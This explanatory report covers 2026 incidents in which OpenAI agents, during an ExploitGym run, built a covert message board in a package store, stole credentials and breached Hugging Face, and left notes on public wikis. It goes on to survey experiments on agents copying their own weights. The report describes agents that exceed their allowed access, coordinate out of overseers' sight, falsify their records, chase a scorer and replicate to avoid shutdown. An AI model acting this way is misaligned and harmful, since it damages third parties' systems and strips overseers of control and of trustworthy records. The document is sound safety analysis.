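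The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

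In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises to study what the agents had done.

### How a package store became a shared memory

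Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone and without internet access. They still had to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a package store, an internal server that fetches software from the internet and keeps copies. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Many sandboxes shared a login to the store, so agents could read what others had written there.

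Agents began leaving notes in the store while OpenAI was still training the models. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a message asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that an agent would often start by saving a note for its own later use, and that agents that found the note then inferred that others were present.

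This gave the agents a second memory that OpenAI had not designed. An agent's official history ended with its run, but anything it put in the store stayed there for later agents to find. Carlini's compiler agents had shared progress files in a similar way, but Carlini had set up their repository for that purpose.

In a July copy of the main message board, Wijk and colleagues found about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, which agents had split into about a million pieces because each entry could hold only a short string. If the messages averaged 150 characters, they came to about 9.5 megabytes, or 2.4 million tokens. That is too much for a million-token context window, but the one-megabyte-a-second connection in the earlier examples would carry them in about ten seconds.

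The board let one agent continue another's work. An agent started the board on the evening of July 8, after concluding that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget asked for its notes. The first agent posted a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

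Agents also saved copies of their notes on the board in case their sandboxes reset. A few left scripts that would post information there after their own runs had ended. The agents developed personal mailboxes and rules for pausing work on shared resources. They eventually added digital signatures, because any agent could post under another's name. These arrangements did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead, and several complained that others were ignoring their requests to pause.

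### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may still have a solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that for 30–40% of the target programs, the intended flaw can't be used to reach the flag. That is above 22%, perhaps because OpenAI accepted any correct flag, regardless of how the agent obtained it.

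OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The more reasoning it allowed them, the more likely they were to find the board and take part. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products do, again to measure the upper limit of the agents' ability.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they could already produce, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

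The two reports differ somewhat on why this led the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. Both motives were common. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89.

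Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to do so.

### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board by July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those on the board were 6% of the total. But more than 90% of the agents on the board when the attack took off joined it.

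On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal passwords and then to run the agents' commands. By July 13, they had run code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

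Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its later reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. It includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also corrected its account of the duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

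When Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, it did not know whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, so it had no provider to ask to cut off the model calls. It could only repair its own systems, cancel its credentials and ask others to do the same.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This let it continue the investigation without sending the stolen credentials to another company.

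OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alarm about unusual account activity led OpenAI's security staff to the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, a detail from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

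### What survived when OpenAI cleared the store

OpenAI had already disrupted the agents once, without understanding what it had disrupted. The agents used the package store so heavily that it went down on July 4. Security staff found an unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline and replaced it with a fresh one on July 6, which erased the old message board. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new sandboxes and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators.

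The tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt store. By that evening, agents were leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names. No earlier notes remained on the store for them to learn this from, so the habit probably came from the weights.

OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use. When agents got better results by using the board or other improvised channels, training reinforced whatever led them to do so. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

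The model had apparently learned a tendency from its training without keeping any record of the old board. The agent that started the main board in July took about seven hours to go from creating a test folder to posting a request for help, and it described the idea in its written reasoning as a new discovery. A capable model without that training might have done the same thing, because the circumstances were much the same as before, with many agents, tasks that looked impossible and one server they could all reach. OpenAI has published no comparison to separate the two explanations, but it thinks the training made the idea more likely to occur to the agents.

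On July 19, agents running a different research model got into the store. The model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had received different training in the later stages. These agents found a stolen key and some code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to become administrators again. Their weights could not have contained that key. Earlier agents had stolen it on July 13, and the new agents got it six days later by reading files.

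In a similar case, Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later set of agents rediscovered the message board after July 13 and adopted the digital signatures the first set had invented. The investigators did not pursue this case because it fell outside the dates OpenAI had asked them to study.

These events suggest that the agents' activity could continue in two ways. A model with the habit could build a new board in an empty store, and a different model could continue the old work if the store was still full. Clearing the store was therefore not enough to stop the activity on July 6, and retiring the first research model without clearing the store would not have been enough on July 19.

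The agents had also kept material outside OpenAI. They stored credentials and files in an account at another company and posted data in public Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages agents exchanged through the package store during the period studied. Wijk and colleagues think other services carried only a small minority of the communication, though in a separate incident OpenAI agents left notes on public wikis.

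### How much the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that probably wrote them. They estimate that their records cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. The only payment METR and Redwood took from OpenAI was about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

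The investigation had other, more important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read was from July 7 or later. They did not examine the extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They could not run the research model and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

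Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found several errors in the model's work, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were all obvious tests, but subtler changes would have been harder to spot.

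In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues do report that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the intended flaw.

### Whether the weights left OpenAI

In its two August accounts, OpenAI did not report that an agent copied any model's weights, but it also did not say that it had checked for this and ruled it out. Copying therefore remains possible, though it seems unlikely.

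OpenAI says that by July 23 it had shut down the known work using the research model's family and "locked down" the corresponding weights. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version. It moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. The public account calls this quarantine. A company might take these steps after a theft, but it would also take them to stop its own staff from running a model that had just attacked somebody.

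The main reason to doubt that the weights left is that, in the design Redwood described, an agent's sandbox and the weight files are on separate servers. The cluster that agents took over on July 19 supported OpenAI's virtual machines, which is consistent with it being on the sandbox side of that design.

The model's size also makes copying less likely. The largest single download OpenAI mentions was 731 megabytes. The one-terabyte model in the earlier examples is nearly 1,400 times as large, and a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes would still be about 137 times as large. These ratios are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the research model's size.

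The agents also had little reason to copy the weights. They were trying to get a passing score on tasks in OpenAI's test, and a copy of the model elsewhere would not have helped. None of the motives Wijk and colleagues list for agents joining the attack involves escape or survival. But the researchers ran twelve searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, none for attempts to copy weights. Their evidence also stops six days before agents got furthest into OpenAI's own systems.

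Critics had good reasons to ask for proof. OpenAI had failed for days to notice that agents were on the internet, so not noticing a copied model would be only weak evidence that none had been copied. On July 19, agents also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. OpenAI mentions a few, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, but does not say whether any gave access to weights or to an inference server. A company would also have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about a lost model.

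Other calls for openness were more general. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and for OpenAI to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report, published in August, explains much about the break-in but does not directly address the weights. A later bill cites the incident.

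OpenAI could make a much stronger case by publishing a list of the systems that could read the weights, the records of who had read them, and the amount of data that had left those systems. An outside investigator would have to check the records, preferably on machines that the agents had never reached. This might not prove that no copy exists, but it would be much better evidence than the general design of AI companies' servers.

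Some critics also suggested that a harness could have left without the weights. An agent could put its notes and a small program on a rented computer, then use a stolen credential to call a model at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no case of this. A search for missing weight files would not find such an agent, but its calls would still have to pass through OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25, any outside harness that depended on it would have stopped working, even if nobody knew the harness existed. The harness could have continued with a different model.

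### What ended the activity

Several people and companies interrupted the agents, in some cases without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI or what they were doing.

| Date in July | What happened | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI replaced the package store and cancelled the agents' credentials for it | They lost the old board and built a new one by July 8 |
| 12 | Many runs ended at the same moment | They lost the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply |
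| 13 | Hugging Face cancelled credentials and asked the cloud company Modal to close off a customer's computer that agents were using | They lost their way into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 | OpenAI ended the test runs, closed 311 storage areas, deleted 22 administrator accounts and cut network access | They lost model calls, shared memory and logins within about a day |
| 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the research model's family and locked down its weights | No one could easily restart the same models |
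| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main research model and models derived from it | Even a surviving harness could no longer call them |

The events of July 12 are the clearest evidence of how much depended on model calls. Most of the agents' runs ended, although the board, the stolen credentials and the agents' access to Hugging Face were all still there. Wijk and colleagues don't know what ended the runs, but they think it was some outside process, because so many stopped together and none of the agents had mentioned an approaching deadline. Nobody appears to have ended the runs because of the attack, since OpenAI had not yet discovered it.

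The remaining agents had less success against Hugging Face, but on July 13 they regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. The partial shutdown left a serious risk because even one agent with the notes and credentials of hundreds of agents could do considerable damage.

OpenAI had complete control over the model calls but was slow to use it. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and identified the improvised message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 19, the alarm sounded at 12:03, and responders began ending the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a cluster.

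OpenAI stopped the test runs and removed the board, then locked down the weights as a precaution against a restart. It could end the runs so thoroughly only because the models were on its own servers.

### The same model in a different harness

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether the harness had affected the agents' behaviour. It measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task. The models in the incident had run with short, general instructions. With the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate of such attempts could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the incident's setup.

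This effect is much larger than the one harnesses had on programming ability in Liu and Han's tests. A model's weights may therefore be a good guide to its abilities but a considerably weaker guide to how it will behave in a given setting. Someone who stole the weights could leave out the protective instructions, as OpenAI did to measure hacking ability.

However, the result is preliminary. OpenAI credits the harness of its Codex coding agent in one part of its report and the ChatGPT harness in another. It doesn't give the number of trials or the baseline rate, and it changed the harness and the prompt together, so readers can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI also writes "can drop", so the improvement may have been smaller under some conditions.

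A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough for a test this large. Suppose that 5% of agents would attack outside systems with the short instructions and 0.05% with the product harness. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 1,000 to 10. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.9995<sup>20,000</sup>,

or more than 99.99%. The other agents would probably be less willing to join it, since they would have the protective instructions too, but the first attacker could still leave its discoveries where others would find them.

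OpenAI therefore also added monitoring. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, an automated system must now review the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it could say so only after learning what to look for. In August it also reported that it had tightened network isolation, further limited access to weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point.

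Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule had applied on July 19 and someone had been available to respond at once, that day's alarm would have led to a pause by about 12:33. Agents began reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

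## The notes OpenAI agents left on public wikis

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents given an ordinary web research task kept shared notes on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. Anyone could edit the site, but people had done so only 20 times in the previous decade. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' main message board was in OpenAI's package store, where OpenAI could erase it, but DseWiki belonged to somebody else. A volunteer moderator was the only person deleting the agents' notes there.

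Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the notes in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit. The four published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki on September 4. Reuters covered it the same day in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

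### Questions with a 65-second limit

Each task usually consisted of five questions whose answers were somewhere on the web. In one example that Von Arx and colleagues describe, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. It then had about 43 minutes to search and experiment before it saw the next question. It had very little time for the remaining questions, in one case 65 seconds. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read web pages without posting anything. The researchers could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

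The dates below come from their report, except the date of the moderator's first clean-up. That date and the size of the June peak come from *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents tried to edit a different public wiki, the earliest attempt in the report |
| May 24 | Agents first posted on DseWiki, leaving lists of useful links |
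| June 2 | A moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam |
| June 16 | Agents began messaging each other and made about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | An agent noticed the deletions and made a backup page |
| June 21 | Visitors with OpenAI-related internet addresses first appeared on the wiki |
| June 22 | The agents' edits stopped abruptly |
| July 1–2 | Agents made a last burst of edits, on a different topic |

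Published totals for the whole period vary. Von Arx and colleagues count about 18,000 posts, and the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names that agents gave themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

Reuters and some other outlets report more than 15,000 edits. This differs from the researchers' total, apparently because the Reuters figure covers only DseWiki, while the researchers' total also includes posts on related wikis. The researchers' downloadable dataset is smaller than both, with 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot.

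### What a later agent could gain from the notes

The first notes were links to sources. From June 16, agents also posted answers and details of when later questions would arrive. Agents that had already received a question sometimes left the answer for others that would get the same one, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Agents also shared advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

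Stored answers were very useful because the time limits were so short. If each step (one model call and the action that follows) takes 15 seconds, an agent with 65 seconds can take four steps. An agent that needs eight steps to find a figure on a statistics website will run out of time. A later agent that has the address of the page where the answer is stored needs only two steps, one to open the page and one to submit the answer.

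The notes reduced the number of model calls an agent needed, but it still needed calls to read the next question, check whether an old answer fitted it and send the result. The agents seem to have known that their time was limited, because they set up regular signals to find out when their runs would end. These signals would not have let them keep working after that point.

It is unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model might have learned its address in training, so new agents already knew it. The weights would then have held the address, but the notes themselves were on the wiki. The agents could also have found the wiki independently by searching for the same kind of site. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

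### Deleting notes from somebody else's website

On June 19, an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a notice about the deletions that included the words "If this page vanishes, try", followed by the name of a backup page starting with ZZZ, which the moderator would presumably reach last. This crude backup gave other agents more time to copy what they needed.

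One person could hardly keep up with the agents. In the week from June 16, they made an edit every 47 seconds on average, day and night. At ten seconds per page, a moderator would need nearly 13 hours to delete the 4,584 pages in the dataset, even if no agent replaced any of them. The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. Leitner also told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch, as reported in Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

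Deleting a page did not necessarily destroy its text. DseWiki's software keeps a history of all edits longer than 64 characters, and Von Arx and colleagues used it to reconstruct most of the deleted pages. An agent that looked there could presumably have read them too. *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* (Chris, 2026), an article on the German technology site ifun.de, reports that write access to the wiki has since been restricted. This makes it harder for agents to add notes but doesn't remove existing copies.

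There are now more of those copies. The researchers host the agents' posts on their own website, with personal information removed, and Willison turned the data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download. Publication was the right choice, since it let other people check the findings and search for more, but it also means that no one can now delete the agents' notes. Most of the notes are probably of little use to a new agent, because they answer specific questions from one test.

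In July, OpenAI was able to replace its package store within two days. But to clear the agents' notes from the web, it would have to find every site the agents used and persuade every owner to help, and even the owners might not be able to remove everything.

### What stopped the edits in June

Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI stopped the agents. The agents had edited the wikis on 26 of the 30 days before June 22, and they stopped one day after the first visit from an OpenAI-related address. Their activity had peaked two weeks after the moderator first tried to clean up the wiki, so the cleanup didn't stop them.

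The timing is good evidence, but a test that happened to end on schedule that day would look much the same from outside. Either way, the wiki was still online and agents could still write to it, as others did on July 1. The notes most likely stopped because no agents with that task were still making model calls. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI held the weights throughout, so it could have refused those calls from the first day if it had known about the wiki.

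OpenAI has not said when it found out. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki on June 26, which suggests that several employees knew by then. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before September and kept quiet about it while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both could be true if senior staff learned of it later than other employees.

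*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. I am less sure that disclosure would have prevented it. OpenAI's staff already had one warning on June 27, when they traced an alert about unusual network activity to the company's own tests and let the tests continue. Publicity might have made them take the alert more seriously, and website owners would at least have known what to look for.

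### How sure the attribution is

There is little doubt that the agents on DseWiki were OpenAI's. The early evidence was circumstantial. About half of the agents' account names referred to OpenAI, but anybody can call an account OpenAIResearcher. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI addresses were stronger evidence.

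OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement in which OpenAI called the case an instance of misalignment, meaning that its models had not followed human intentions. The European Commission also said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. OpenAI would be very unlikely to report another company's agents as its own.

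OpenAI disputes parts of the story. Four people told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged one. It also rejected a security researcher's claim that the agents' tampering with the wiki was attempted hacking. OpenAI regards the case as separate from the Hugging Face attack, as do Von Arx and colleagues. OpenAI had allowed the wiki agents to read the web, while the agents in the later attack were not supposed to have internet access.

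Several other things remain unknown, including which model the agents used and why they behaved as they did. Von Arx and colleagues could read only what the agents had posted. OpenAI has the agents' written reasoning, which would be much better evidence of their motives.

### How outsiders found more sites

The researchers began their original search after the Hugging Face attack by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis. The researchers recognised that the posts on DseWiki were written by agents partly from the speed of the edits and their intense focus on technical questions.

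Their published data made later searches much easier. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent looking for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere within hours. Other investigators matched strings of data, or looked for discussion of the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

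By September 9, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff had found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18, and Von Arx's group had counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than 10. The sites included personal websites, wikis about games, and link-shortening services at two universities. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, according to Axios, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

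The attribution is therefore weaker for these sites than for DseWiki. Matching names and data are good evidence when the posts date from May to July, because nobody could have copied them from a dataset published in September. But DseWiki was public all along, so another company's agents could in principle have read it and imitated it. The method would also probably miss a group of agents that used different names and worked on different questions.

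*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, mostly to leave links that would help with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question.

DeGraff also found that agents had collected other people's exposed API keys and used them to get crime statistics from an FBI website. The data were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database. The agents' requests, which included one user's key, ended up in a public log on a Vanderbilt University statistics page, though the university had never meant to store an agent's credentials. Anyone who found the key there could have used it until its owner or the FBI cancelled it, whatever OpenAI did with its model.

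OpenAI told Reuters that its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may well be true, since Reuters compared much of the behaviour to spam. On September 16 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases, along with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

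### What investigators established in October

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, studied a longer period, from March to September 20. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company traced OpenAI agents to 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. The figure can't be added to the earlier counts because it includes sites from which agents took data, most of it public, as well as sites where they left notes. Asymmetric also found attempts to create accounts and to retrieve results through unintended channels.

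The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own services and published its findings on October 5. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages and tried unsuccessfully to fetch data from other websites through the foundation's public note-taking tool. Other agents, which the foundation thinks OpenAI probably also ran, used the tool to keep notes about their tasks. In OpenAI's package store, such private notes had been the first step towards a shared message board, but the foundation found no sign that other agents had used the notes on its tool.

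## Experiments in which agents copy themselves, weights included

The agents in the Hugging Face and wiki incidents depended on model calls that OpenAI could refuse. An agent that took its weights with it would not depend on OpenAI in this way.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which an agent obtains a copy of its weights, earns money to pay for computers, and spreads to so many of them that nobody can shut it down. METR argued that a misaligned agent can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and switch it off, and that the ability to replicate raises this limit.

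Researchers have since tested most of the scenario in laboratories. In nearly all the tests, the agent started with access to the weights, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent could steal weights that a company was guarding.

### Copying a folder to another machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran one of the first complete tests, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They combined each of 32 models with the same simple harness and told each agent to create a running copy of itself in a second container. A copy counted only if both the model and the harness were running there and responded to a message. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

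The researchers gave the agents a lot of help. Each agent could read a single folder containing its weights, harness code and start-up scripts. The prompt included login details for a service that supplied the second container, which had a suitable chip. The agent still had to work out what the files did, transfer them, install software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements, and start everything. The folder contained the code that manages the agent's memory but not the agent's history, which was in the running program, so the copy presumably started without that history.

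The two best agents, which used a Mistral and a Qwen model, each succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may have been able to.

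Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because a copied agent that relied on a hosted model would still depend on the company's server.

The researchers also tested one of the Qwen models in harder scenarios. In one, the agent read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and it copied itself to another server although nobody had asked for a copy. But it had been told to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade, so copying itself was a fairly natural way to follow its instructions. In another, the researchers told the agent to prevent its program from being killed, and it set up a second program that restarted the first whenever they stopped it. These were individual successful runs, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

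### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations that test parts of the scenario separately. They cover four abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining money or computing power, running a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. The tests ran in sandboxes with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers, and no agent had to go through the whole sequence.

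In the first results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would meet it (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> is about 52%). On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model met the standard on nine evaluations.

RepliBench is the only one of these experiments that required agents to get past protection on the weights. It used security measures of varying strength, including encryption, and models struggled with the more realistic ones. They also failed completely at an identity check that required them to produce a fake selfie and a matching identity document.

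AISI later published new results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the computers they ran on. These figures predate every model released in 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do, but the tasks are simpler than their real equivalents. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions.

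Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan and RepliBench studies point in opposite directions. The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because the Fudan team gave each agent its weights and the login for a second computer, while RepliBench tested whether agents could obtain such things themselves. An agent can be good at copying weights it has been given but bad at obtaining weights that are protected.

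### Copies that keep a service running

An agent that copies itself when ordered to may not do so during ordinary work. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) therefore gave agents a job in which copies were useful. They tested 21 models on a cluster, a group of computers that can start extra copies of a program on command. In one of two settings, the agent had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. Nobody told it to replicate, but adding copies of the service was the sensible solution. The researchers measured whether it added more than it needed.

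Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 copies and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen 2.5 72B created 66 and exceeded it every time. GPT-4o exceeded it only once but created 38 copies, so that trial probably produced around 20. Zhang and colleagues consider more than half of the models to have a pronounced tendency to replicate out of control.

These agents only had to command the cluster to run more copies, without transferring any weights. The weights of Claude and GPT-4o were on their developers' servers, so the cluster could not have copied them. The test therefore measures judgement about resources more than the ability to escape. Creating six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, but the copies are still on a cluster whose administrator can delete them.

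In a more worrying variation on the test, the researchers forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with its job of keeping the service fast. OpenAI's o4-mini then created copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped creating them. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made too many copies in the main test, still created copies in every trial.

The laboratory's February 2026 update to its wider risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination. This comes closer to METR's concern, because the agent can respond by working against whoever is shutting copies down. But a service's owner would normally want an agent to restart copies that keep disappearing, so such a test is informative only if the agent has reason to know that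 a person is removing them on purpose.

### Agents that had to break in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had agents break into the computer they would copy themselves to, whereas the Fudan agents had been given one. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up servers that each had one simple flaw and no defensive software. They gave the agent a server's address and told it to break in, install a model and a harness there, and start them.

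The agents that used open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Those that used Claude or GPT models could not, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept those weights, so the researchers had these agents copy Qwen's weights instead.

| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
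| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |

When the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it produced a working Qwen agent on the captured server. Anthropic could have stopped the original by refusing its calls, but that would not have affected the copy.

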